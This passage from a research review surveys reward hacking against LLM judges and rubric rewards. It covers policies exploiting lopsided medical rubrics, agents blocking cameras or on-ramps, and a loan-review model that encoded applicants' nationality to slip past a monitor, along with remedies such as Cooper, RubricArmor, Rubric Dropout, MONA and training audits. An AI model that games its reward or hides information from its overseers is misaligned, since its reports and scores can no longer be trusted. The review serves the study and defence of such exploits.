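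The stronger judge looks safe by these measures, but the same panel reversed its preference when it judged the medical answers without the rubric. It preferred the trained policy's answers to the starting model's on 85.8% of questions with the rubric, but preferred the starting model's on 78.4% without it. The trained policy's answers were more complete, but also far longer and less accurate. About 90% of the rubrics' weight rewarded an answer for including something, and under 9% penalized errors or unwanted material. HealthBench has a similar but milder imbalance, so a rising score there is weaker evidence of quality than it seems.

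Here the policy exploited the rubric rather than the judge's mistakes, so a judge that applied the rubric perfectly would have rewarded it just as highly. A stronger judge still reduced the loss in quality. The panel's ratings of overall quality, made without the rubric on a 1-to-7 scale, fell by 2.26 points for the medical policy trained with the weak judge and by 0.95 for the one trained with the strong judge. The study has only one training run for each combination of judge and subject, and its ground truth comes from other language models, which may share some of the judges' blind spots.

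Wang and colleagues planted a bonus for irrelevant features in a rubric judge and measured how much exploiting it hurt the policy's performance. Their 4-billion-parameter policy scored 42.8 on HealthBench before training and 47.4 after training without a bonus. It scored 44.4 after training with a bonus for particular words, 43.2 with a bonus for blessings, and 36.1 with a bonus for self-praise. In two of the three cases, the policy exploited the bonus and still became slightly better at the task, so someone who compared it only with the starting model would have thought that training had worked.

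### More capable policies

A more capable policy can carry out exploits that a weaker one can't. In *The Effects of Reward Misspecification*, Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt (2022) tested this with nine flawed, hand-written rewards in a video game and in simulations of traffic, a pandemic and insulin dosing. They trained neural networks of different sizes on each reward, with the largest between 100 and 10,000 times the size of the smallest.

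For five of the nine rewards, the true reward fell as the networks got larger. For four of those, it fell sharply at a particular size, where the policy switched to a different kind of behaviour. Pan and colleagues call this a phase transition. One of the four was the traffic exploit described earlier, in which cars rewarded for average speed block the on-ramp. Only the larger networks did this, while smaller ones learned to merge onto the motorway and slowed other traffic only slightly.

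Gradual improvements in skill can cause a sudden change like this. Suppose merging honestly always earns a reward of 10, while blocking the ramp earns 20 if the policy controls the car well enough and 0 otherwise. If blocking succeeds 45% of the time, it earns 9 on average, so training favours merging. At 55%, it earns 11, so training favours blocking. This small gain in skill may completely change the policy's behaviour, and tests on the weaker policy would show honest merging with no sign of the coming change.

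Capabilities other than size also mattered. When Pan and colleagues let cars control their acceleration more finely, the proxy reward stayed about the same and the true reward fell. But greater capability did no harm under four of the nine rewards. In the video game, one proxy rewarded a plane for surviving while firing as little as possible. Planes controlled by larger networks flew better, survived longer and so scored more points, which was the true goal. The outcome depends on whether the extra skill helps more with the task or with the exploit.

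Experiments with language models have found less consistent effects. Gao and colleagues compared policies with 1.2 and 6 billion parameters, and both peaked at almost the same KL divergence, with almost the same gap between proxy and true reward. Mahmoud and colleagues repeated their medical experiment under the weak judge with policies of 14 and 32 billion parameters. The exploitation rate started near 39% and rose by about 25 points for both, as it had for the 7-billion-parameter policy.

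Raychev, Lile and Rafailov (2026), in *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models*, trained policies to write stories, using 4-billion-parameter judges that compared two stories at a time. Larger policies peaked earlier, but only when the judge wrote out its reasoning before deciding. With that judge, policies with 0.6 and 1.7 billion parameters peaked near the end of the 460 recorded steps, a 4-billion-parameter policy around step 320, and an 8-billion-parameter policy around step 130. When the judge gave its verdict immediately, the 8-billion-parameter policy didn't peak until step 450.

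The language-model studies covered a much narrower range of policy sizes than the simulations, with the largest policy at most about 13 times the size of the smallest. The exploits may also have been easier. Stopping a car at the right moment takes skill, but even a small language model can write an answer that meets half of a criterion. If every policy in a comparison can already carry out the exploit, a larger one gains little from its extra ability. There could still be a threshold beyond the sizes researchers have tested.

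### Weaker judges

Wang (2026), in *Who Sets the Pace of Judge Hacking?*, varied the judge and the policy separately. The policies were Qwen2.5 models with 0.5 and 1.5 billion parameters, trained on grade-school mathematics problems from GSM8K. At the start, they solved 33% and 61% of 200 test problems, respectively. Eight language models served as judges in 12 judge-policy pairings, with two to four training runs each. The judge received the problem and the policy's solution, but not the correct answer, and was asked whether the solution was correct. The reward depended on how strongly the judge favoured "Yes" over "No".

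To compare the judges fairly, Wang set a threshold for each pairing at which the judge accepted 80% of correct answers before training. If *f* is the judge's current false-positive rate at this threshold and *f₀* its rate at the start, the fooled fraction is

(f − f₀) / (1 − f₀).

The exploitation fraction is 0 when the judge is no easier to fool than at the start, and 1 when it accepts every wrong answer. In the table, exploitation begins when this fraction stays above 0.3 for two checks in a row, and the depth of exploitation is the fraction's average over steps 101 to 150. Discrimination is the probability, measured before training, that the judge scores a random correct answer above a random wrong one.

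| Judge | Policy | Discrimination | Exploitation began | Depth | Accuracy at step 150 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 7B | 0.5B | 0.885 | Step 49 | 0.37 | 33% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 1.5B | 0.873 | Step 45 | 0.41 | 61% |
| Qwen2.5 3B | 0.5B | 0.844 | Step 17 | 0.82 | 25% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.5B | 0.842 | Step 23 | 0.67 | 30% |
| OLMo-2 7B | 0.5B | 0.829 | Step 17 | 0.85 | 21% |
| Qwen2.5 3B | 1.5B | 0.808 | Step 23 | 0.65 | 59% |
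| Llama 3.2 3B | 0.5B | 0.762 | Step 19 | 0.83 | 11% |
| OLMo-2 1B | 0.5B | 0.759 | Step 13 | 0.99 | 2% |
| Qwen2.5 1.5B | 0.5B | 0.740 | Step 14 | 0.98 | 9% |
| Qwen3 0.6B | 1.5B | 0.702 | Step 18 | 0.98 | 47% |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 1.5B | 0.697 | Step 34 | 0.80 | 44% |
| Qwen2.5 1.5B | 1.5B | 0.677 | Step 17 | 0.97 | 43% |

Judges with better discrimination were exploited less deeply (rank correlation −0.69, 95% interval −0.94 to −0.14). Within each model family, the larger judge was also exploited less deeply, but size predicted depth poorly across families. With the smaller policy, depth ranged from 0.37 to 0.85 among judges of 7 to 8 billion parameters.

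Training did not clearly improve accuracy in any pairing, and no pairing's average accuracy rose by more than 4 percentage points at any check. With the 3-billion-parameter Qwen judge, the smaller policy's acceptance rate on the test problems rose from 57% to 91%, while its accuracy fell from 33% to 25%.

The policies might have been unable to learn much in so few steps, so Wang repeated the training with correctness as the reward. The larger policy's accuracy rose by 5.4 points, with an interval from 1.3 to 9.6, which suggests that the judges' rewards had limited its improvement. The smaller policy gained 2.2 points, which could be chance. Its failure to improve with the judges is therefore weak evidence against them, but a limited ability to learn doesn't explain why its accuracy fell to 9% or 2% with the weakest judges.

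Training hardly improved the policy's answers in the test, where it always chose the most likely next word. The training logs could suggest otherwise, because in 11 of the 12 pairings the answers written during training became more accurate at first, with accuracy rising from 51% to 74% in one case. The policy writes these answers with some randomness, to explore different solutions, and training mostly made them more like the answers it gives in the test. The same thing happened when correctness was the reward.

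The exploits were ordinary wrong solutions that contained none of the stray symbols or empty phrases seen in the earlier mathematics experiments. In one example, the policy correctly worked out that three people had drawn 5, 8 and 28 pictures but gave the total as 31 instead of 41, and the 7-billion-parameter judge accepted the answer. In a sample of 220 accepted answers that the automatic check had marked wrong, the first error was usually a mistake in setting up the problem.

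This may explain why discrimination was a useful guide here. In the experiments by Lyu and colleagues, however, the more accurate judges were, if anything, exploited more often. Discrimination measures how well a judge recognizes ordinary wrong solutions, not how well it rejects answers such as "{".

### Does the gap set the pace?

The damage done by a weak judge could depend on the judge's own ability alone or on how much more capable it is than the policy. Wang attributes the second view to Kenton and colleagues (2026), who found that exploitation sped up when they weakened a judge that was already weaker than its policy, and to Engels and colleagues (2025), who modeled oversight mathematically. If the judge's lead matters, designers would need to keep improving the judge as the policy improves, whereas if only its own ability matters, they could keep using a good judge to train stronger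 policies.

Wang defined the gap using the judge's discrimination *D* and the policy's starting accuracy *a*:

gap = log(D / (1 − D)) − log(a / (1 − a)).

Wang chose two pairs of policy-judge combinations before running the experiments that completed them. In each pair, the policy with the larger gap also had the weaker judge.

| Pair | Policy and judge | Gap | Exploitation began | Depth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
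| 1 | 0.5B with Qwen2.5 3B | 2.40 | Step 17 | 0.82 |
| 1 | 1.5B with Qwen2.5 7B | 1.49 | Step 45 | 0.41 |
| 2 | 0.5B with Qwen2.5 1.5B | 1.76 | Step 14 | 0.98 |
| 2 | 1.5B with Qwen2.5 3B | 0.99 | Step 23 | 0.65 |

In both pairs, exploitation began sooner and became more severe where the gap was larger. If the gap had determined the pace, exploitation should have begun no sooner there. Under a stricter definition of the start of exploitation, which Wang had chosen in advance, it began 3.5 times sooner in the first pair and nearly twice as soon in the second.

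These results suggest that the gap isn't the whole explanation, at least for judges larger than the policy, but they don't show that the judge's ability is the whole explanation either. The second half of the formula is constant for any one policy, so the gap and the judge's discrimination rank the judges in the same order. We can distinguish the two explanations only by comparing results from different policies, and there were only two.

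Across the 12 pairings, the step at which exploitation began had a correlation of 0.51 with discrimination and 0.15 with the gap, but both intervals include zero. The depth of exploitation had correlations of −0.69 and −0.30 with the same two measures, and the interval for the difference between them reaches zero. These intervals are too narrow because they assume the pairings are independent, when many share a judge or a policy. Policy size had no consistent effect. The larger policy began exploiting the 3-billion-parameter Qwen judge later than the smaller policy did, but by one definition it began exploiting the 7-billion-parameter judge sooner.

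The experiment also barely tests the case that concerned Kenton and colleagues, where the judge is weaker than the policy. Only one judge was smaller than its policy, and it solved 58.5% of the problems compared with the policy's 61%. The policy fooled this judge almost completely, but it had also almost completely fooled the comparison judge, which left little room to see a larger effect. Testing the gap properly would take several policies that differ widely in ability, including some clearly better than their judges.

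### A better evaluator can be a worse reward

Raychev and colleagues found that improving a judge's accuracy can make it less useful in training. Their ground truth was a judge with 32 billion parameters, trained to predict which of two Reddit stories had received more votes. They used its labels on pairs of human stories to train smaller judges, with 0.6 to 14 billion parameters. At each size, one judge gave its verdict immediately and another reasoned first. On pairs of human stories set aside for testing, the judges that reasoned were more accurate at every size.

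The researchers then used both versions to train policies. In seven of eight matched comparisons, the policy trained with the less accurate judge reached a higher peak, as rated by the large judge. The average difference was 126 Elo points, enough to win about two comparisons in three. Policies trained with the judges that reasoned also fell further from their peak by the end of training, by an average of 130 points compared with 60 for the others.

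The same thing happened during the training of a single judge. A 4-billion-parameter reasoning judge was 79.2% accurate after 250 training steps and 82.3% after 300, but the earlier version trained the better policy.

As with the judges tested on stored videos, a judge's accuracy on human stories may not carry over to what the policy writes as it learns. Which pairs the judge gets wrong also matters, because some errors change the policy much more than others. Raychev and colleagues didn't measure either effect directly. Their two versions also differed in how they were trained, so the comparison doesn't show that reasoning itself made the judges worse as rewards.

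A more serious doubt about the ground truth is that the large judge may have favoured stories that suited judges like itself, since it gave immediate verdicts and came from the same family as the smaller judges. When a different model compared the best stories from two of the settings, it preferred those from the setting with immediate-verdict judges in only 42 of 80 cases. In one setting, 94% of the highly rated stories opened with the same line. These results suggest that the policies may have exploited the large judge too, through biases it shared with the training judges.

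Larger judges generally trained better policies, even when the judge was already larger than the policy. With a 4-billion-parameter policy, the best immediate-verdict judge was the largest, at 14 billion parameters. This result is consistent with both sides of the argument about the gap between judge and policy, since a larger judge is both more capable and further ahead of the policy. It also means that a judge already well ahead of the policy can still be worth improving.

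### The shape of the growth

Exploitation tends to grow smoothly when it occurs alongside real improvement, as in the experiments with reward models and medical rubrics. The true reward can then keep rising for a long time. When Raychev and colleagues weakened the penalty that kept their policy near its starting point, its best true rating rose from 357 to 1,122 over the range they tested, with no clear sign of a limit. Results from that range alone can't show whether the rating would fall if the penalty were weakened further.

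Exploitation grows more abruptly when it depends on a distinct behavior that the policy has to discover. In five of the six planted-bonus runs where Wang and colleagues saw exploitation, use of the rewarded feature increased by at least 40% in the 100 steps after exploitation began. The exception was a rigid format that the policy could produce only 66% of the time when asked directly, compared with at least 95% for the other features. Even with a larger bonus, the format took about 140 steps to go from 20% to 30% of answers. Chance can determine whether the policy discovers an exploit at all. When Zhou repeated the self-play experiment five times with a 12-billion-parameter Gemma model, the judge's acceptance rate rose significantly in only three runs.

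Exploitation has to level off once the judge accepts nearly everything. With the 7-billion-parameter Qwen judge, it seemed to level off much earlier, at a depth of about 0.4, and it isn't clear why. But that figure covers only steps 101 to 150, and one of the Llama judges was still becoming easier to fool after step 150, so some of these apparent limits may just be slow growth.

The true reward also doesn't always rise and then fall. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026) defines overoptimization as the stage at which further gains in proxy reward reduce the true reward. In Wang's experiments, some policies never reached that stage, because they stayed about as accurate as they were at the start while the judge accepted more and more of their answers. Following the standard advice to stop training when the true reward peaks would have left these policies roughly where they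 began.

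## Tests of remedies: changing the judge, the evidence it sees, or the training

Stopping training early limits the damage from a flawed reward but doesn't fix the reward. Other remedies change what the judge sees, the judge itself, or how the agent learns from the judge's scores. The fairest test of a remedy is to train one agent with it and another without it, then compare both against the ground truth. Many of the tests below fall short of this, either because they used another language model in place of the ground truth or because the agent trained without the remedy never exploited the judge.

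### Keeping the agent's descriptions away from the judge

*Generating a Diversity of Challenging Programming Puzzles with Autotelic Generative Models* (Pourcel, Colas and colleagues, 2023) describes ACES, a search system that writes Python puzzles. ACES doesn't use reinforcement learning, but it has a judge that can be fooled. It asks a language model, the generator, for a puzzle that requires a particular combination of programming skills. A labelling model then decides which of 20 skills the puzzle requires. ACES files the puzzle under the skills the labelling model chose and later shows it to the generator as an example.

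In early experiments, the generator wrote simple puzzles whose descriptions listed the requested skills, whether or not the puzzles needed them. The labelling model accepted these claims, so ACES filed the puzzles under rare skill combinations. It then picked them too often as examples, which spread the misleading descriptions. Dharna and colleagues add that this happened when the researchers started the archive with only three puzzles. The generator put its claims in comments above the code, and mislabelled puzzles filled most of the archive, so the system seemed to be producing great variety.

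The two accounts of the repair differ slightly. According to Pourcel's team, a separate model call wrote a new description without access to the list of skills requested from the generator, and the labelling model received this description with the code. Dharna's team write that the labelling model received only the code. In both accounts, the labelling model no longer received the generator's own claims. Pourcel's team say that this mitigated the problem, but they don't report how many labels were false before and after.

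A judge should rely on evidence that the agent can change only by doing the task. Writing "this puzzle requires recursion" is much easier than writing a puzzle that requires it. The puzzle's code is better evidence than its description, although the generator could give its functions misleading names. Running the code provides even better evidence. ACES measured difficulty by having another model attempt each puzzle 50 times, and it discarded puzzles that were never solved. A puzzle could exploit this measure by accepting any answer with a probability of 1 in 50, which would make it look both solvable and extremely hard. ACES describes this possible exploit but reports no observed cases.

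The NetHack check violated the same principle, because the agent could change what the screen showed without going anywhere. The oracle-sober variant removed that option. The principle is harder to apply to an essay or a medical answer, because the policy writes everything the judge sees. A designer can remove the policy's remarks about its own work, but the judge still has to see the work to grade it.

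### Several judges, or a better calibrated one

An older remedy is to train several reward models and combine their scores cautiously, for example by using the lowest. *Rubric Dropout* (Yang, Guo and colleagues, 2026) cites two 2024 papers on such ensembles. Coste and colleagues reported that ensembles help against overoptimization, and Eisenstein and colleagues reported that they reduce reward hacking but don't eliminate it.

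How much an ensemble helps depends on whether its members make the same mistakes. Suppose three judges each accept a certain exploit on 30% of problems. All three accept it on only 2.7% of problems if their errors are independent, but on 30% if they err on the same problems. Independence is a risky assumption, because in Zhou's self-play experiment, judges from other companies also accepted more of the trained policy's wrong answers. The designer also has to pay to train and run every model in the ensemble.

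Improving a single judge's probabilities can make it more useful. A judge is calibrated if about 80% of the answers it scores at 0.8 are correct, and likewise for other scores. In *Calibrated Decision Rewards*, Agnihotri and Kapoor (2026) gave a model with about 26 billion parameters a specially trained output layer and asked it whether answers to mathematics problems were correct, without ever showing it the correct answers. They averaged its probabilities over both orders of the two options, then adjusted them using two numbers fitted to 1,024 labelled answers from other models.

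They trained a 1.7-billion-parameter policy on this reward and on three alternatives. One was a judge built on the same underlying model and adjusted in the same way, but using ordinary next-word probabilities. The calibration error is the average gap between the judge's probabilities and the true success rate on the policy's answers.

| Reward | Accuracy after 100 steps | Calibration error |
|---|---|---|
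| No training | 72.2% | – |
| Random | 72.8% | – |
| Judge with next-word probabilities | 75.5% | 0.141 |
| Judge with trained output layer | 76.8% | 0.074 |
| Correct answers | 76.9% | – |

Training the policy with the better judge worked about as well as training it with the correct answers. But the better judge's lead of 1.3 points over the other judge could be due to chance (95% interval −0.5 to 3.1), and there was only one run for each reward. The policy didn't visibly exploit either judge, since the average reward stayed 4 to 6 points below true accuracy with one and 9 to 13 points below with the other. The experiment shows that a good judge can replace the correct answers in this setting, but it doesn't test whether calibration prevents exploitation.

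When Agnihotri and Kapoor trained only on problems that the policy mostly failed, the judge became overconfident, giving an average probability of 0.28 when 17% of the answers were correct. The policy reached 74.1%, compared with 75.3% for one trained on the correct answers, a difference that could again be due to chance. The judge accepted 9 to 10% of wrong answers throughout, with no sign of the rise that exploitation would cause. The researchers suggest refitting the two numbers on about a hundred labelled hard answers.

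A policy can exploit even a perfectly calibrated judge, because calibration depends on the mix of answers being scored. Suppose a judge gives each of 100 answers a score of 0.8, and 80 of them are correct. The judge is calibrated on those answers. But if the 20 wrong answers all share an unusual layout, a policy that learns to write only wrong answers in that layout will still earn 0.8 for each one.

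### Retraining the judge as the agent learns

The policy's answers change during training, so the judge could change with them. *Cooper* (Hong, Yan and colleagues, 2025) updates both the policy and the reward model at every step. The method relies on a rule-based checker that compares a mathematical answer with the correct one. The checker recognises only 63% of correct answers, because it often can't extract an answer in an unusual format, so it is a poor source of rewards. But 96% of the answers it accepts are correct, so it is still a good source of correct examples.

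At each step, the reward model scores the policy's answers, and the policy learns from the scores. Then the system picks one of the policy's answers that the checker accepts, and asks another language model to rewrite it so that it ends in a wrong answer. The reward model learns from this pair by minimizing

−log σ(score of correct answer − score of wrong answer),

where σ converts the difference into a probability. The loss is small when the correct answer scores much higher.

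Hong and colleagues report that Cooper reduced reward hacking and raised average accuracy by 0.54% for a 1.5-billion-parameter policy. The accuracy gain is small, but avoiding a collapse late in training could matter more. Cooper also requires training a second model and using a third to write the wrong answers.

Cooper's weak point is that its wrong examples are rewritten versions of good solutions, so the reward model never learns from the exploits the policy has found. If every answer the policy gives to a problem is just "{", the checker accepts none of them, so the system can't build a pair and skips the update for that problem. Cooper therefore seems to stop correcting the reward model on problems where every answer is an exploit. The reward model could still learn to reject an exploit from pairs built on other problems, if what it learns there carries over.

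Retraining the judge can also cause its errors and the policy's exploits to reinforce each other. In Cooper, the known correct answers limit this, because the checker rejects a wrong number however the policy presents it. Open-ended writing has no such checker. If a language model labelled the new examples, it could mark the policy's exploits as good, and the judge would learn to reward them more reliably. ACES had a similar loop when mislabelled puzzles became examples for the next ones. The problem would be hard to detect from the training scores, because the judge would increasingly favour the policy's answers. A designer could check for it by having a person or an unchanged copy of the original judge score a fixed share of the answers.

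### Repairing the criteria before training

In *Rubric Armor*, Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) try to find the flaws in a rubric before training starts, whereas retraining responds to exploits after the policy has found them. In their system, RubricArmor, one language model plays several roles, including an attacker that writes an answer that meets every criterion but fails the task. In one example, a rubric for a question about the capital of France checks only that the answer names Paris, so an answer that puts Paris in Asia gets full marks.

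A quality judge, which can't see the rubric, then decides whether the defect is real and serious. If it is, a repair agent revises the rubric. The system keeps the revision only if the bad answer no longer gets full marks and a reviewer finds that the other criteria are still sound. The process repeats for up to seven rounds, stopping early if three rounds in a row bring no change.

The researchers tested the rubrics on nine sets of paired answers in which one answer in each pair was known to be better. Rubrics written in a single attempt identified the better answer in 70.1% of pairs, compared with 77.1% for repaired rubrics and 74.0% for the best competing method. Accuracy was only 71.7% when the attacker described possible defects without writing an answer that had them, so writing out the bad answers seems to help. The repairs mostly made existing criteria more precise, and the average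 number of criteria rose only from 4.36 to 4.66 on one benchmark.

Policies trained on the repaired rubrics also did better. A 3-billion-parameter policy had a length-corrected win rate against a reference model of 15.6% before training, 18.2% after training on the unrepaired rubrics, and 24.3% after training on the repaired ones. For a 4-billion-parameter policy from a newer family, the figures were 40.0%, 41.7% and 42.4%. But GPT-4.1 judged these comparisons and GPT-4.1-mini supplied the rewards, so both may miss the same flaws. Yang, Zhang and colleagues say their evidence that the method reduces reward hacking is indirect, because they didn't track false rewards during training.

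In *ImpossibleRubrics*, Qin, Xie and colleagues (2026) had 11 language models write rubrics for questions that the supplied evidence couldn't settle. Another model then wrote a dishonest answer to each question, aiming for a high score. The attack succeeded if the answer broke a list of rules about what the evidence supported and scored at least as high as an honest answer. Across 150 questions, it succeeded against 8% of the rubrics from the best model and 26% of those from the worst, though a rubric that one attacker fails to exploit can still have flaws.

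One question asked for the exact probability that the drug ivermectin prevents COVID-19, although the evidence included no prevention trials. The rubric treated the missing trials as proof that the probability was 0.0%, so an answer giving that figure scored 100 out of 100, while the honest answer scored 36. Telling the models to guard against such overclaiming didn't solve the problem. Rubrics written to match the rules about the evidence were never exploited on the 45 hardest questions, so better criteria can prevent these attacks when someone has already worked out what an honest answer may claim.

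### Penalties, early stopping and random criteria

A KL penalty keeps the policy near its starting point, but in the experiments by Gao and colleagues it only had the same effect as stopping training earlier. The penalty's effect also depends on which policy it measures distance from. Cooper's published pseudocode resets the reference policy to the current one at every iteration, so the penalty limits how far the policy moves in one iteration but not how far it moves over hundreds.

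Early stopping needs a measure that shows when quality has peaked. Yang, Guo and colleagues trained an 8-billion-parameter policy on medical rubrics, with GPT-4o-mini as the judge. Every 20 steps they had a stronger model, Claude Sonnet 4.6, score the policy's answers on a separate test. The stronger judge's score peaked around step 240 and then fell, while the training judge's score on the same answers kept rising.

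Their remedy, Rubric Dropout, randomly removes some of the criteria at each training step. In a step, it scores all the answers to one question on the same remaining criteria so that they are compared fairly. The training judge still marks every criterion in one call, so the method needs no extra judging. The table shows the stronger judge's scores for the 8-billion-parameter policy.

| Criteria dropped | Medicine, peak | Medicine, steps 400–600 | Science, peak | Science, steps 400–600 |
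|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 31.2 | 28.2 | 67.5 | 50.4 |
| About 30% | 30.9 | 29.2 | 69.4 | 56.8 |
| About 50% | 31.5 | 30.1 | 69.8 | 57.4 |

Dropout had little effect on peak quality and a larger effect on the decline that followed. In medicine, a designer who could find the peak would have done about as well by stopping training there. Quality still fell with dropout. In science, it fell 21.5 points from its peak without dropout and 16.4 points with half the criteria removed. Results for smaller policies were less consistent, and a 1.7-billion-parameter policy gained nothing in medicine when half the criteria were removed. There was only one run per setting, and the stronger judge's scores are not ground truth.

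The effect is limited partly because, before GRPO rescales the rewards, dropout shrinks every answer's average advantage by the same factor, so an exploit remains just as rewarding relative to honest work. Dropout also adds noise, especially to answers that depend on one criterion. Suppose one answer has an advantage of 4 points from a single criterion, and another has 1 point from each of four criteria. If each criterion has a 50% chance of being dropped, both advantages average 2, but the first has a standard deviation of 2 and the second a standard deviation of 1. The researchers suggest that this noise slows learning of narrow exploits more than learning of broad improvements, but they present this as an intuition, not an established explanation.

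Near-duplicate criteria weaken the effect of random dropping. If two criteria reward the same thing and each has a 50% chance of being dropped, both disappear only 25% of the time. Dropping them as a pair raises this to 50%, and it improved late scores further in both subjects. However, removing 60% of the medical criteria gave slightly worse late scores than removing none. A competing method that gave more weight to criteria on which the policy's answers differed had a late score of 27.0, compared with 28.2 with no remedy.

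Criterion dropout would probably help little if an empty phrase leads the judge to give credit for every criterion, because the phrase would still earn full marks whichever criteria remain. Dropout also can't add a criterion that the rubric lacks.

### Rewarding each step by its expected value

Some exploits, such as the one involving the NetHack agent's corpse, need preparation. Ordinary reinforcement learning reinforces early actions that lead to later rewards, so it can teach an agent to set up a false success. *MONA* (Farquhar, Varma and colleagues, 2025) stops later rewards from reinforcing earlier actions. Its agent learns at each step only from the immediate reward and an overseer's estimate of how useful the action will be later.

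They tested the idea on a task where a language model first writes tests for a program and then writes code to pass them. The model is rewarded for tests that are valid and correct, even if they check very little. The figures below are invented to show the calculation.

| Tests | Reward for tests | Later reward for code | Ordinary total | Overseer's estimate | MONA total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
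| Thorough | 1 | 0.6 | 1.6 | 0.5 | 1.5 |
| Trivial | 1 | 1.0 | 2.0 | 0.1 | 1.1 |

Ordinary training favours trivial tests because they make the second step easy, whereas MONA favours thorough ones. This works even if the overseer doesn't recognise the exploit, as long as it sees no particular value in trivial tests. Over ten runs, agents trained the ordinary way earned high visible rewards but did badly on high-quality hidden tests. Agents trained with MONA earned lower visible rewards but did much better on those tests.

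Farquhar and colleagues found the same contrast in two other settings. In one, a language model reviewing loan applications learned to pass on the applicant's nationality in coded form to get past a monitor. In the other, an agent in a simple grid world was supposed to score with one block, but it obstructed the camera and then scored twice. MONA prevented both exploits, but they can return if the overseer's estimate depends on what actually happens after the action.

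MONA can't prevent an exploit that takes only one step, such as answering with a colon, and it would have prevented only part of the NetHack exploit. The agent would have had no reason to eat the corpse to earn 500 points later, unless the overseer approved. But once the agent was hallucinating beside a monster, each press of Enter had about a 1 in 384 chance of earning the 500 points immediately. That averages 1.3 points per press, far more than a typical message earned. An agent that ate a corpse for other reasons could still have learned to press Enter for the points.

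The method may also reduce performance, since the agent won't learn a good strategy that the overseer doesn't foresee. The researchers therefore don't recommend it for current systems, but propose it for future ones whose plans people might not understand.

### Which flaws the remedies address

The remedies apply to different parts of the system, and most of the newer ones have been tested only on text.

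| Place of the flaw | Tested on agents in environments | Tested only on text or code |
|---|---|---|
| Judge misreads its evidence | Training on failed attempts (SOLE-R1), new instructions (Demo2Reward) | Ensembles, calibration, Cooper |
| Agent can write the evidence | – | Separate descriptions in ACES |
| Criteria or success check are wrong | Oracle-sober | RubricArmor |
| Training amplifies the flaw | Repetition discount, BiMI, χ² penalty, MONA in a grid world | Rubric Dropout, MONA in two language-model tasks |

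A remedy can fail completely if it targets the wrong part of the grading process. A calibrated judge with a bad rubric will give confident, accurate verdicts on the wrong criteria, and repairing the rubric doesn't help if the judge marks unmet criteria as met. Even a remedy that targets the right part may cover only the exploits its designer thought of. When Lyu and colleagues blocked the first pattern a policy exploited, a different one took its place.

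Some of the text remedies should carry over to robots, though less easily. An attacker can quickly write a thousand bad answers, but staging a thousand misleading scenes for a robot's camera would take a simulator or a lot of time. The rule about evidence applies directly to robots, and mounting the camera where the arm can't move or block it would be a simple experiment.

### Auditing the judge during training

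Designers also need a way to detect exploits that the remedies missed. The proxy reward can't do this because it also rises when the judge accepts more failures. In the science experiment with Rubric Dropout, the average training reward late in the run was 94.8% without dropout and 95.7% with half the criteria dropped, but the stronger judge's scores for the two policies differed by 7 points.

An audit checks a sample of the agent's attempts with a method whose results never affect the reward. The designer can set aside problems whose correct answers the judge never sees, or have a person watch some of a robot's attempts. Agnihotri and Kapoor recorded whether each of the 25,600 answers in a training run was correct but didn't use this information in the judge-based rewards, so they could tell that their policy hadn't exploited the judge.

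A larger audit can detect a smaller rise in the judge's error rate. Suppose the judge accepts 5% of failed attempts before training, and the designer wants to know if this rises to 15%. They check 100 failures and raise an alarm if the judge accepted at least 10. This gives a 2.8% chance of a false alarm if the rate is still 5%, and a 94% chance of detecting a rise to 15%. Detecting a rise from 5% to 7% with 90% probability, at a false-alarm rate of 5%, would take about 1,200 failures. An agent that succeeds in 80% of its attempts has to make about 500 attempts to produce 100 failures.

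Repeating the audit creates more chances for false alarms. Over 30 audits in a run where nothing has changed, the chance of at least one is about 58%. Waiting for two alarms in a row reduces this to about 2%, though the designer then learns of a real problem one audit later. An alarm can also occur without exploitation, because as an agent improves, its remaining failures may be closer to success and harder to judge. The designer should check whether the failures that the judge accepted have something in common, such as a phrase or a position of the gripper.

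A language model can do the checking, but it costs money and makes errors of its own. The stronger judge in the Rubric Dropout experiments cost about 20 times as much as the training judge. If each audit covered as many answers as one training step, auditing every 20 steps would roughly double the cost of judging.

The choice of auditor can also change the measured exploitation rate. Qin and colleagues kept the same 45 rubrics, dishonest answers and scores, and changed only the model setup that decided whether an answer broke the rules. The rates with three different setups were 33%, 76% and 67%. An auditor that is too strict or too lenient by a constant amount can still reveal a trend, as Yang, Guo and colleagues point out, but only if the designer uses the same one throughout. If its errors change as the policy changes, the trend can mislead too, so a person should check some of its verdicts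 both at the start and late in training. A designer who uses the audit to decide when to stop training, or which version of the policy to keep, needs a separate set of problems for the final measurement, because the chosen version may have scored well partly by luck.
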